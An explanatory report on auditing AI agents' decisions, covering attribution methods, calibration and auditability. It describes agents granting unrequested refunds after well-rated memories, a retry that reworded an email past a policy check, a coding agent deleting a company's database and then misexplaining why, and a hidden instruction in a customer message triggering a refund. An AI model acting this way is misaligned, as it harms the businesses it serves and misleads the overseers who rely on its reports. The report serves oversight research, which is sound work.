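# Auditing the Decisions of AI Agents: Attribution, Calibration and the Independence of the Auditor

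## What an audit of an agent's decision examines

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a large language model, that takes a sequence of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and run code, search the web and handle payments. An audit of an agent's decision examines one thing the agent did. The auditor reconstructs what happened, looks for what led the agent to do it, and assesses how far anyone should trust the agent with similar decisions. Auditing is an old practice in accounting, where an auditor checks a company's books for people who cannot check them themselves. Complete records and an examiner with no stake in the result help make a financial audit worth reading, and they matter in audits of agents too.

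### How an agent runs and what it leaves on record

A language model takes in text and produces text, and a developer turns it into an agent by running it in a loop. The software gives the model its standing instructions and the user's message. The model writes its reasoning and then a request to use a tool, such as a search of an order database. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a final reply or action. Many agents also have a memory, which is a store of notes and past cases outside the model. The software retrieves entries that look relevant and adds them to the text. An agent's behaviour can therefore change as its memory changes, even if the model stays the same.

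An agent's trajectory is the ordered record of one run. *The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it formally. At each step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and produces an action $a_t$, which depends on the whole history so far, $H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$. Actions include passages of reasoning as well as tool calls, and observations include the user's request, tool results and retrieved memories. The paper then divides the run into components, each a single observation or action, and labels each one as user, thought, tool, observation or memory. A run with steps 0 to $T$ has $2T+2$ components. The last, $a_T$, is the target action, meaning the action being audited, and its explanation might lie in any of the other $2T+1$.

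A trajectory of this kind records what the model read and wrote, but not its internal computation. The "thought" components are also text the model wrote, and they may not match what drove the action.

The logs that companies keep tend to record even less. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the data returned. In another example, an agent sends an email, and the log omits that a policy check blocked an earlier version, that the agent tried again with different wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent complied with the policy from the start or got around it on a retry. The paper also points out that a trace shows what each step did but not what the step relied on, so anyone who wants to know why an agent acted has to infer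 it.

### A refund nobody asked for

Qian and colleagues open with a customer service case in which a customer asks for news of a delayed parcel and the agent issues a refund. The agent's memory contained earlier refunds that had earned high scores, and they say this memory overrode the customer's request.

The shop has paid out money in response to a question about delivery, and it will probably do so again. No tool crashed, and the customer may well leave a good review. Methods for diagnosing agent failures can't be applied here because they start from a signal such as a wrong answer, an execution error or an unfinished task, and there was none.

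The case is an illustration, not one of the eight trajectories on which the paper tests its method. However, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with that paper, demonstrates the behaviour experimentally. The researchers wrote 40 cases set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a history of past actions and the feedback they had earned, followed by a new request. The researchers tested seven language models, and a language model and a human judge both assessed the responses. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had scored well in the past over what served the user or the business. Without the memory of past actions, the rate was zero for every model. When the researchers told the agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for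 themselves, the average rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

The researchers wrote those histories by hand, so the figures show what a skewed memory does to an agent but are little evidence of how often a working agent acquires one. A second experiment comes closer to measuring that. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a single model and tested the agent on ten queries after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until the check at round 60, when it abruptly collapsed. According to the logs, at some point after round 50 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating for it. One model in one scenario is little evidence of a general rate, but it does show that a single well-received refund can be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Amla (2026), an executive at the IT services company Kyndryl, describes an agent at an unnamed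 company that began granting refunds more freely after one glowing public review, though this is a vendor's anecdote and adds little to the experimental evidence.

### What led to it, and how far to trust the next one

An auditor examining the refund wants to know what led to it. The memory entry is the obvious candidate, and the experiments make it plausible, but they concern how models behave across many cases. This refund might also have come from an instruction to keep customers happy, a lookup that showed the parcel as lost, or something in the customer's message. Attribution methods try to estimate how much each earlier part of a trajectory contributed to a target action.

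An auditor can ask an agent why it acted, but the answer is more text from the system under examination, so the auditor needs some way of checking it against the rest of the evidence. *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, describes a case at PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software. A coding agent called Cursor, running on the language model Claude, deleted the company's data in nine seconds. When the founder asked why, the agent replied that it had broken its own rules and quoted one that forbids destructive "git" commands unless the user requests them. But git is a tool for managing versions of program code, and the company lost a database. The reply did not explain what led the agent to delete the data.

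The auditor also checks whether the agent's confidence in such decisions is justified. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that a refund is the right response. If it is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the decisions it makes with that level of confidence will be right. One decision is not enough to test this, so the auditor needs many comparable decisions with known outcomes.

The auditor also needs to decide what "right" means. In the refund case, 0.9 may be quite accurate if a right decision is one that customers score highly, because people like getting their money back, but it could be far too high if a right decision is one that the shop's refund policy supports. The memory in this case holds evidence only about customer scores.

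An auditor can't infer either answer from the other. An auditor might trace the refund to one sentence in memory and still not know how often the agent gets refunds right. An agent with an excellent record can also make a decision that nobody can explain.

### Testing beforehand, watching during, auditing after

In benchmark evaluation, developers run an agent on prepared tasks before release and score the results. One such test, ToolEmu, uses a language model to simulate 36 sets of high-stakes tools, so that an agent can make dangerous mistakes without consequences. A test like this could easily miss the refund agent's problem. A newly released agent has an empty memory, and the models that Shao and colleagues tested behaved safely without accumulated memory. Their simulated service agent would also have looked fine in week one, because its fault developed later, with experience.

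Monitoring takes place while the agent runs. Some monitoring tools only record and display what the agent is doing. Others, such as Nian and colleagues' Aegis, can intervene. Aegis sits between the model and its tools and allows each tool call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A human monitor is much slower. The founder of PocketOS watched an agent delete his data and could not stop it.

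A rule that no refund goes out unless the customer has asked for one would have stopped this refund, if someone had thought to write it. But the shop would still have no explanation for the attempt, and the agent would likely try the same thing with the next customer. Nian and colleagues therefore argue that auditing is still necessary when controls can block actions, because people need an explanation for a blocked action and a trace for an allowed one. They treat runtime controls as a main source of the evidence that auditors later use. Auditors can work only from the surviving record, and they cannot recreate a field that nobody captured.

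### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. Auditability is a property of systems that produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the process of examining that evidence. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable.

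They derive the requirements from the form of a finished verdict, which they write as $V = (s, c, \nu, r, \sigma)$. $s$ is the action under audit, $c$ its context, $\nu$ the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, $r$ the component or chain of components responsible, and $\sigma$ the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each element depends on one dimension of auditability. The last column below applies the five dimensions to the refund.

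| Dimension | The auditor's question | What the refund record would need |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The refund call, with amount, order, time and the tool's response |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The memory retrieval, and any retries, blocked attempts or approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide compliance from the record? | Whether the customer asked for a refund and whether anyone approved it |
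| Responsibility attribution | Who or what was responsible? | The chain from customer to agent to refund tool to payment service |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Policy checkability is the least obvious of these. A check of the record against a policy can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every step that could bear on the policy, the auditor cannot decide compliance, however many events the log contains. For example, if a shop requires a manager's approval for large refunds but its log has no approval field, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the shop followed the rule, even if every refund is recorded.

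The proposition covers only structural policies, which are rules a machine can check. A machine can't check "Refunds must be reasonable", which is probably the rule that the refund broke.

The other four depend on evidence integrity, since even a complete record is of little use if someone could have rewritten it. The paper grades evidence integrity from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At level 2, a cryptographic fingerprint links each entry to its neighbour, so changing one breaks the chain. At level 3, digital signatures let an outsider verify the record without relying on the system that made it.

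*Auditable Agents* is a position paper, and its evidence is partial. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of them in tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper uses these weaknesses as a proxy for gaps in auditability, which the scan did not measure directly. The tools used to gather the evidence come from the authors' own group, and the authors acknowledge that they have not fully audited any deployed system. For now, the framework is more useful as a list of requirements than as a proven procedure. A lack of auditability does seem to matter to some businesses. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* reports a survey of more than 2,500 industry leaders, commissioned by the communications company Sinch, in which 16% cited poor auditability as a reason for withdrawing an agent.

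The verdict $V$ also leaves out both of the auditor's questions about the refund. Responsibility attribution traces who or what carried out and passed on an action, whereas attribution in Qian and colleagues' sense identifies which earlier parts of the trajectory made the agent choose it. A shop could fill in all five elements, on a signed record, and still not know why the agent sent the money or whether its 0.9 was calibrated, though it would have the material to find out.

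### Who takes part

An audit involves several parties. The developer builds the agent, often on a language model from another company. The deployer puts the agent to use; in the refund case this is the shop, which would typically write the standing instructions and hold the logs. The audited system is the agent together with everything it runs on, including its model, memory and tools. The auditor may be a member of the shop's staff, an outside firm, another AI system or, in a self-audit, the agent itself. The reader of the report, perhaps a manager, a regulator or a customer with a complaint, has to rely on the findings and usually cannot repeat the work.

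An auditor may share an employer, a source of income or an underlying model with the system being audited. How independent must the auditor be for the audit report to be more credible than the system's own account?

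## What attribution means and how it is computed

Attribution can give the earlier parts of a trajectory several kinds of credit for a target action, and someone who asks why an agent did something may want any of them. Suppose the refund agent's run went like this (the details are invented):

1. The standing instructions tell the agent to keep customers happy and to make only reasonable refunds.
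2. The customer asks where order 4471 is.
3. The memory returns a note that earlier refunds earned high scores.
4. An order lookup shows that order 4471 cost £38 and is running late.
5. The agent writes a thought: a refund should satisfy this customer.
6. The agent refunds £38 on order 4471. This is the target action.

### Five meanings of "why"

An auditor might want to know which text made the refund more probable. The memory note is a good candidate, and so is the thought in step 5, because a model that has just written that a refund would help is very likely to issue one.

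Or the auditor might want to know which part would have changed the outcome if it had been different. Deleting the memory note may not have changed it. If the instruction to keep customers happy was enough to produce a refund by itself, the agent would have given the refund without the note, even though the note also pushed toward one.

A compliance officer would ask which policy permitted the refund, and possibly none did. The rule about reasonable refunds is relevant to the action but does not permit it, and it may not have influenced the model.

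The accounts department would ask where the £38 came from. The amount came from the order lookup, but the lookup doesn't explain why the agent decided to make a payment.

An engineer who judged the refund a failure would look for the step that caused it. The call in step 6 moved the money, but it only carried out the agent's decision in step 5. The engineer might also go back to the earlier session, outside this trajectory, in which the agent stored the memory note.

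*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the text that caused a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies text that supports the statement. If a model misreads a document and makes a false claim, the claim has a contributive source but may have no corroborative one. The compliance officer's question is mostly corroborative, so a method that correctly identifies causes can still give a wrong answer to it.

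Attribution is harder for agents because one action can contain several decisions. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain why the agent cancelled, while the booking number came from the customer's original request. A single ranking of the history by importance doesn't separate the reasons for cancelling from the source of the booking number.

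### Scoring the recorded action

Several methods use a language model's ability to assign a probability to any text, including text it has already written. The auditor gives the model some version of the history, appends the recorded action, and reads off the probability the model assigns to it. The model doesn't generate anything new. Researchers work with the logarithms of these probabilities, which are negative. A log-probability of −1.9 is a probability of about 15%, and −5.4 is about 0.5%.

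Qian and colleagues start by revealing the trajectory one component at a time. After each component $C_i$ they score the target action $a_T$ given everything up to that point, and they credit the component with the change:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

A large positive likelihood gain $g_i$ means that the action became much more probable when component $i$ appeared. The formula gives no gain for the first component because there is no earlier score to subtract. If that component holds the standing instructions, an auditor who wants to measure their effect has to add a score for an empty history.

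Computing the gains in order matches how an agent works, since each step can depend only on earlier ones, but it also favours the agent's own restatements. In one of the paper's eight test cases, a user had told a fitness coach agent about a knee injury from squats. When the user later asked to train legs again, the agent recommended gentle exercises. The component with the highest gain was the agent's earlier reply, in which it had switched to a safer plan, and not the user's injury report, which had prompted the switch. This reasonably identifies what raised the probability of the recommendation, but an auditor would still have to trace the reply back to the injury report.

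Once likelihood gain has picked out a component, Qian and colleagues score its sentences in two ways. Write $\hat{C}$ for the history up to and including that component, and $s$ for one sentence in it:

$$\text{Drop}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid \hat{C}) - \log p(a_T \mid \hat{C} \setminus s)$$

$$\text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid \hat{C})$$

Drop measures how much the action's log-probability falls when the sentence is missing, so it tests whether the sentence is necessary. Hold compares the sentence alone with the whole of $\hat{C}$, so it tests whether the sentence is sufficient. The final score is their sum. The term for the full history cancels in the addition, which leaves

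$$\text{Drop}(s) + \text{Hold}(s) = \log p(a_T \mid s) - \log p(a_T \mid \hat{C} \setminus s)$$

In other words, the score compares the sentence by itself with everything except the sentence.

In another of their cases, similar to the refund, a household finance agent told to be extremely frugal recommended a $1,000 ergonomic chair. Likelihood gain identified an earlier message in which the user described ignoring the agent's advice and buying an expensive laptop. Drop and hold then gave its highest rank to the sentence saying that the laptop had helped the user earn $800, which suggests that this one successful purchase outweighed the agent's instructions.

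Leave-one-out is simpler and older. The auditor deletes one part of the complete history, scores the action again, and puts the part back:

$$\text{LOO}(C_i) = \log p(a_T \mid C) - \log p(a_T \mid C \setminus C_i)$$

For a history with $n$ parts, this takes $n+1$ passes through the model, which is a lot of computation when the parts are sentences and the history is long. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to reduce it. The auditor can store and reuse the model's computation on the text that precedes the deleted part, which saves about half the computation without changing the result. The auditor can also delete whole paragraphs first and then examine sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered, because a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. A smaller model from the same family can do much of the scoring. Together, these methods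 could make the calculation 300 or more times faster, with some loss of accuracy.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues' ContextCite deletes many parts at once. It proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random subset of the parts to keep, with each subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
2. Compute the probability $f$ of the original output given what remains, and convert it to $\log \frac{f}{1-f}$, which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better.
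3. Repeat, typically between 32 and 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which parts were present. Each part's weight is its attribution score.

The fitting procedure, called LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues justify this by observing that only a few sentences usually matter to any one statement, which is also why the method needs few trials. In their example about Antarctic weather, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. If no part of the context receives much weight, an auditor can infer that the model probably relied on something it learned in training.

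The linear model assumes that the effects of different parts add up. This assumption held well in the Antarctic example, but it fails when parts duplicate one another or matter only in combination. Deleting a random half of an agent's trajectory can also leave a tool result with no call before it, so the model may react to the odd history as well as to the missing content.

Two other problems affect every method that scores a fixed action. The first arises because the recorded text includes the order number and the £38. If the auditor deletes the order lookup, the model has almost no chance of guessing the amount, so the probability of the recorded action falls sharply. The lookup then scores as the main cause of the refund, whether or not it influenced the decision to give one. Scoring only the part of the action in question partly solves this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define scores for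 any selected stretch of output, given the output before it, so an auditor can score the name of the refund tool and leave out the amount.

The other problem is that deleting a component leaves the later steps in place. If the auditor deletes the memory note but keeps the thought it led to, the refund may look just as probable as before, and the note gets little credit. Qian and colleagues reduce this problem in their sentence scores by cutting off the history after the chosen component, but leave-one-out over the full history still has it.

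### Two notes with the same content

Duplicated evidence makes these methods disagree sharply. Suppose the refund agent's memory contains two notes, A and B, with the same claim that refunds earn high scores. The auditor scores the refund with each combination of notes and keeps the rest of the history unchanged. The figures are illustrative.

| Notes in the history | Log-probability of the refund | Probability |
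|---|---|---|
| Neither | −5.4 | 0.5% |
| Only A, or only B | −2.0 | 13.5% |
| Both | −1.9 | 15.0% |

Leave-one-out removes one note at a time. Removing either note lowers the score from −1.9 to −2.0, so each gets 0.1 and both look irrelevant. Likelihood gain adds the notes in the order the memory returned them. Adding A raises the score from −5.4 to −2.0, and then adding B raises it to −1.9, so A gets 3.4 and B gets 0.1. If the memory had returned B first, B would have gotten 3.4 and A 0.1.

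Shapley values avoid both results by averaging over orders. They come from the theory of cooperative games, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the log-probability of the action when only the parts in $S$ are present, and let $N$ be the set of all $n$ parts. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

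which is the amount that $i$ adds when it arrives, averaged over every order of arrival. There are only two orders here. Note A adds 3.4 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, so its value is $(3.4 + 0.1)/2 = 1.75$, and B's value is the same.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this rule is appealing because it is the only one that satisfies four conditions. Three of them are that the values add up to the total effect, that parts which contribute equally get equal credit, and that a part which never adds anything gets none. The two notes' values meet the first condition, since 1.75 + 1.75 is 3.5, the whole rise from −5.4 to −1.9. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 0.2.

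An exact calculation needs a score for every subset of the parts, and 20 parts have more than a million subsets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), which applies Shapley values to retrieved documents, notes that the exact calculation is feasible only for a small number of documents. For longer histories, auditors have to estimate the values from a sample of the orders in which the parts can be added.

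The two notes together raised the probability of the refund about 33-fold, so the decision depended heavily on the information they share. Neither note was necessary, because either one alone has nearly the same effect. If the shop deletes only one, the probability falls from 15.0% to 13.5% and the problem remains, so the shop should remove or correct both. The 1.75 is a fair division of credit, but it does not predict the effect of any deletion. Removing one note lowers the score by 0.1 if the other is still there and by 3.4 if it isn't.

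The auditor also can't say which note the model relied on. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about questions on long documents, where the same figure often appears in a chart and again in the text. Removing one copy tests whether that copy is necessary, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depends on the fact, but neither test identifies the copy that the model relied on. Among questions that a model had answered correctly and whose key fact had a copy, 41–56% of the answers, depending on the model, stayed correct when the researchers removed the marked passage but became wrong when they removed all the copies. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and none involved agents.

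Agents probably produce more duplication than documents do. A tool returns a fact, the agent repeats it in a thought, and the memory may already hold it from last week. An auditor should look for parts that contain the same information and remove them as a group before concluding that any of them is harmless. Yuan and colleagues found copies automatically and removed them together, and this recovered 78% of the extra effect of removing every copy their annotators had marked.

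This grouping is still necessary with Shapley values. If ten identical notes shared the same total effect of 3.5, each would get 0.35, and an auditor scanning a ranked list might pass over all ten. ContextCite has a similar weakness. Its linear model, fitted without the LASSO penalty to the four possible combinations of the two notes, gives each note about 1.8, and more copies would lower the weights further. Drop and hold does better than leave-one-out here. If the rest of the history contributes little, each note scores about zero while an irrelevant sentence scores about −3.5, so both notes still rank at the top.

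### Running the agent again

In an intervention, the auditor changes one part of the trajectory and lets the agent continue from there, so later thoughts and tool calls can change as well. This shows what the agent would have done instead, whereas scoring shows how probable the recorded action was. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool for this. In its main example, which is similar to the refund case, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, makes the payment and writes a confirmation. Shah argues that blaming the payment call is a mistake, because the agent had already decided one step earlier.

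The tool treats a run as a chain of states $s_k$, actions $a_k$ and tool results $o_k$ that ends in an outcome $y$, which the auditor scores from 0 to 1. The auditor can intervene in five ways: draw the action at step $k$ again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step onward. Language models' outputs are partly random, so one rerun proves little. The tool therefore runs the agent forward $K$ times after each intervention and reports how often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

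Attribution is based on drawing an action again, which gives the agent another chance to decide in the same situation. If the bad outcome becomes much rarer, the decision at that step mattered. However, drawing one step again also redraws every step after it. Suppose the refund agent issues a refund in 4 of 20 runs when restarted just before its thought in step 5. It also refunds in about 4 of 20 when restarted at the order lookup in step 4, because the thought is redrawn too. The lookup then seems to matter as much as the thought.

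Shah's remedy is to treat as the cause the latest step at which redrawing the decision still makes a difference whose confidence interval excludes zero. He calls this step the point of commitment. In this example, if the auditor keeps the thought and redraws only the payment call, the agent refunds in all 20 runs, so the thought is the point of commitment.

The rule locates a decision but does not identify the text that led to it. To test the memory note, the auditor would replace the memory result with an empty one, run the agent from that point, and compare the refund rate with an essential baseline, the rate from reruns that leave the note in place. In a similar method for search agents, *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one retrieved document, keeps the logged steps before it and continues the run from there. It attributes any later difference only to the deleted document. That is justified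 only if the agent would have repeated itself with the document still in place, and Shah points out that hosted models can vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

Steps can also combine to cause a failure. Suppose a refund goes wrong only if the agent misreads the order and skips an approval check. If the auditor holds one mistake fixed and redraws the other, each looks fully responsible, and the credit adds up to about twice the total. If the auditor lets both vary, each looks nearly irrelevant. This is the reverse of the duplicated notes, where either cause was enough. Shah again uses Shapley values, estimated from random orders of the steps. In an artificial test with two such causes, each received about half of the true total of 0.91 (0.44 and 0.45).

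Replay needs no access to the model's probabilities, so it works with commercial models that an auditor can only call over the internet. The tools must be simulated, because rerunning the refund agent 200 times with the real payment tool could issue a real refund each time. Simulation is harder when the agent takes a new path and looks up something it never looked up in the original run, because someone then has to decide what the tool would have returned. The auditor also needs the same model that made the decision, which may no longer be available.

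Other replay methods replace a step with a better one instead of sampling it again. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes CausalFlow, which substitutes a feasible alternative for a suspect step and checks whether the run then succeeds. An engineer can use this to find where a repair would work, but that may not be where the agent went wrong, because a good enough step late in a run can make it succeed despite an earlier mistake.

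### Starting from the auditor's question

The method of Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues takes as input the history, the target action and the auditor's question in ordinary language. It looks for the source, the place where the relevant basis for the action first took effect, and then for the intermediate steps that carried this basis forward. It covers four kinds of question: which policy the action rested on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, and what led to an unsafe action.

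They don't use the agent's own model at all. A small open-weight model, with two or three billion parameters, reads the trajectory and stands in for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. A template turns the question into an alternative action. If the auditor asks where the £38 came from, the alternative is to do something else that doesn't commit to that amount. If the auditor asks about policy, the alternative is to hold off and continue meeting the policy's conditions.
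2. The stand-in model reads the history followed by a choice between the recorded action and the alternative, labelled A and B. The method measures how strongly the model favours the recorded action, then swaps the labels and averages the two results. Call this average $J$.
3. The method computes how sensitive $J$ is to each token, a token being a word or piece of a word. If $e_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ inside the model, the sensitivity is $a_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} J \rVert_1$, the total size of the gradient. One backward pass through the model gives the sensitivity of every token.
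4. Each token also gets a relevance score $R_i$, based on how closely its representation matches the average of the content words in the question. The combined score is $w_i = a_i \exp(R_i/\tau)$. The constant $\tau$ sets the balance, and a small value lets relevance dominate.
5. The method adds up the scores in each part of the history and divides by the square root of the number of tokens, so that long passages don't win simply by being long.

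The full system runs three stand-in models. If all three rank the same part first, the system accepts that part as the source. If they disagree, another small language model chooses among their top candidates.

The ranking changes with the question, so this method suits the compliance officer and the accounts department better than a general measure of influence does. It is weakest at tracing where a value came from. In one example, a shop's customer asked the agent to find a new address in past orders. The agent found the ZIP code in an order record at step 12, used it to update a pending order at step 17, and then used it to update the customer's account. The system named step 17 as the origin. Neither sensitivity nor relevance to the question shows which mention came first.

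A ranking also always has a top result, so if an auditor asks which policy permitted the refund, the system will return a clause even if none did. The benchmark that accompanies the method doesn't test this case, because every question in it has exactly one correct source. The auditor has to read the clause and decide whether it permits the action.

### Having a language model read the trace

The easiest approach to set up is to give the whole trajectory to a language model and ask it what went wrong. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, 2026) describes a system of this kind from Amazon. It begins with a sign of dissatisfaction, such as a customer correcting the agent, and summarises the gap between what the customer expected and what the agent delivered. It then lists the steps of the run in reverse order, from the final response back to the original request. In a single call, a language model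 reads this list and looks for the earliest step inconsistent with what the customer expected. It returns that step and a category of fault, such as an outdated document or a missing instruction. Checking each step in a separate call would have needed 16 times as many calls.

Like other methods that start from a sign of failure, TRACE would probably never examine the refund. An auditor could supply the complaint by hand, writing that the customer expected a delivery update and the agent issued a refund. The model could then work back from that complaint, but somebody would have to notice the refund first.

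The method also depends heavily on the agent's own thoughts. Zhao and colleagues regard phrases such as "According to the KB" (the knowledge base) as the key diagnostic signal, since they name the source behind a decision. If the agent names the wrong source or doesn't mention its memory at all, the model reading the trace can easily be misled. This step doesn't remove documents or rerun the agent, so its result is a judgement about the text, not a causal test. TRACE partly addresses this by treating the diagnosis as a hypothesis, which a second component checks against the actual documents and instructions before recommending a fix. In tests on synthetic traces, this check raised the share of correct recommendations from 33% to 83% for knowledge-base faults, where the system had to decide whether content was missing or out of date.

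### Access and cost

The choice of method often depends on what the auditor can access. Scoring methods need the probability the model assigns to a text supplied by the auditor, and commercial services often don't provide it. The times below come from Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, who ran all the scoring methods on small stand-in models because GPT-4.1, which produced most of their trajectories, is a closed model.

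| Method | What the auditor needs | Work for one action | Measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood gain | Probabilities for supplied text | One pass per component | 6–7 seconds |
| Drop and hold | Probabilities for supplied text | Two passes per sentence in the chosen component | Not measured |
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities for supplied text | One pass per part, plus one | 10–13 seconds |
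| ContextCite | Probabilities for supplied text | A fixed number of passes, here 64 | 10–16 seconds |
| Causal Agent Replay | A runnable copy of the agent and simulated tools | $K$ continuations for every step tested | Not measured |
| Gradients conditioned on a question | A small open-weight model | Two forward passes and one backward pass per stand-in model | 2–3 seconds |
| TRACE | The trace, a complaint and a language model | One model call for the attribution | Not measured |

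For comparison, large commercial models took between 11 and 37 seconds per answer when the researchers asked them to read the whole trajectory and answer the question directly. That delay matters for a shop that wants to examine every refund its agent makes, though it would hardly matter for a single disputed refund.

A leave-one-out score from a two-billion-parameter stand-in measures how the stand-in responds to the trajectory, not how the agent that issued the refund responds to it. The score may well still point to the right passage.

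### What the visible history leaves out

Even with full access to the right model, all these methods assign credit only to parts of the visible history. They show that the refund depended on the memory notes, but not how the model got from the notes to the refund. The model may have copied the pattern of past refunds, or inferred that the shop is generous, or the notes may have triggered a habit of pleasing people that it learned in training. The log-probabilities in the duplicated-notes example are compatible with any of these explanations.

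Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues state that their traces don't describe the model's internal computation, and one of their results supports this. For some trajectories, they could compare the gradients of the model that had acted, Qwen3.5-9B, with those of other models. They used human-checked annotations of the visible record to define the correct sources. Some of the other models' gradients were better at finding these sources, even though those models were less likely to choose the same actions. If the annotations had captured the internal causes of Qwen3.5-9B's actions, its own gradients should have been better at finding the correct sources.

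Some methods examine the model's internal computation. Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect whether they contain a particular piece of information. A probe might show that the activations contain the information that the customer asked only about delivery, but this doesn't establish that the model used it. Activation patching is a stronger test. The researcher runs the model once with the memory notes and once without them, copies the activations at one point in the first run into the same point in the second, and checks whether the refund becomes more probable. If it does, the effect of the notes passes through that point.

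This can identify a place inside the model where the notes influence the decision, which deleting text cannot do. It doesn't solve the problem of duplicates, because a network may have two internal routes to the same output, and blocking one may change nothing while the other still works.

As of October 2026, there is little evidence that internal signals can support audits of agents. In 2024 tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. In 2026 Qian and colleagues tried gradients from Llama-3.1-70B, the model that had produced their trajectories, but ran out of memory on the long cases. Long trajectories are normal for agents, so this is a serious practical limit, although better engineering may remove it.

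Access is a harder limit, because many companies build agents on closed models that they can reach only through the developer's service. Neither the company nor its auditor can read these models' activations, so internal evidence has to come from the developer or with the developer's cooperation.

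## How attributions are tested

Every method in the previous section returns an attribution for any trajectory, even when that attribution is wrong. Nobody can look up the true cause, so researchers test the methods indirectly, and the meaning of a good score depends on the test.

### Kinds of test

Most benchmarks compare the tool's answer with a person's. People mark the part of a trajectory they take to be the source, and the tool scores a point if it picks the same part. A high score shows that the tool's attributions largely match those of a careful reader. This kind of test works for almost any trajectory, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the readers' judgment.

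Researchers can also plant a cause, so that they know the answer in advance. Shah did this with small artificial chains of steps. In one, the second of three steps settled the outcome. His tool identified that step, and redrawing the third had no significant effect. In a more realistic version, the researcher hides a malicious instruction in a tool result and, once the agent obeys it, checks whether the attribution tool identifies the instruction as the cause. The researcher still needs a control run without the instruction, because the agent might have misbehaved anyway for some other reason. Planted causes also tend to be conspicuous. An order to ignore all rules stands out in a trajectory far more than a note about well-received refunds.

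In an intervention test, the researcher removes the part that the tool ranked first and checks whether the agent's outcome changes. The test can fail when information is duplicated, as it did with the two memory notes, because removing one copy leaves the other in place. It is also circular if the researcher measures the change as a fall in the probability of the recorded action, because leave-one-out computes exactly that fall and is therefore bound to score best. Rerunning the agent and counting refunds is a fairer test.

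A sanity check changes something that should change the attribution, then tests whether it does. For example, if the auditor first asks which rule permitted the refund and then asks where the £38 came from, the tool should give different attributions. If it doesn't, it isn't responding to the question. Passing the check doesn't show that the attributions are correct.

### Finding the step where a run failed

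*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first large benchmark for agents. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together on a question. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels.

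The researchers then asked language models to find the same step by reading the whole log at once, by reading it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting it in half and choosing the half they thought contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time. Most of the runs are short and come from automatically generated systems. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues put the chance of randomly guessing the right step in these runs at 19.1%, and all three methods did worse than that with GPT-4o. On the longer runs, which come from a hand-built system, a random guess is right 4.2% of the time, and the best of the three methods was right 8.8% of the time.

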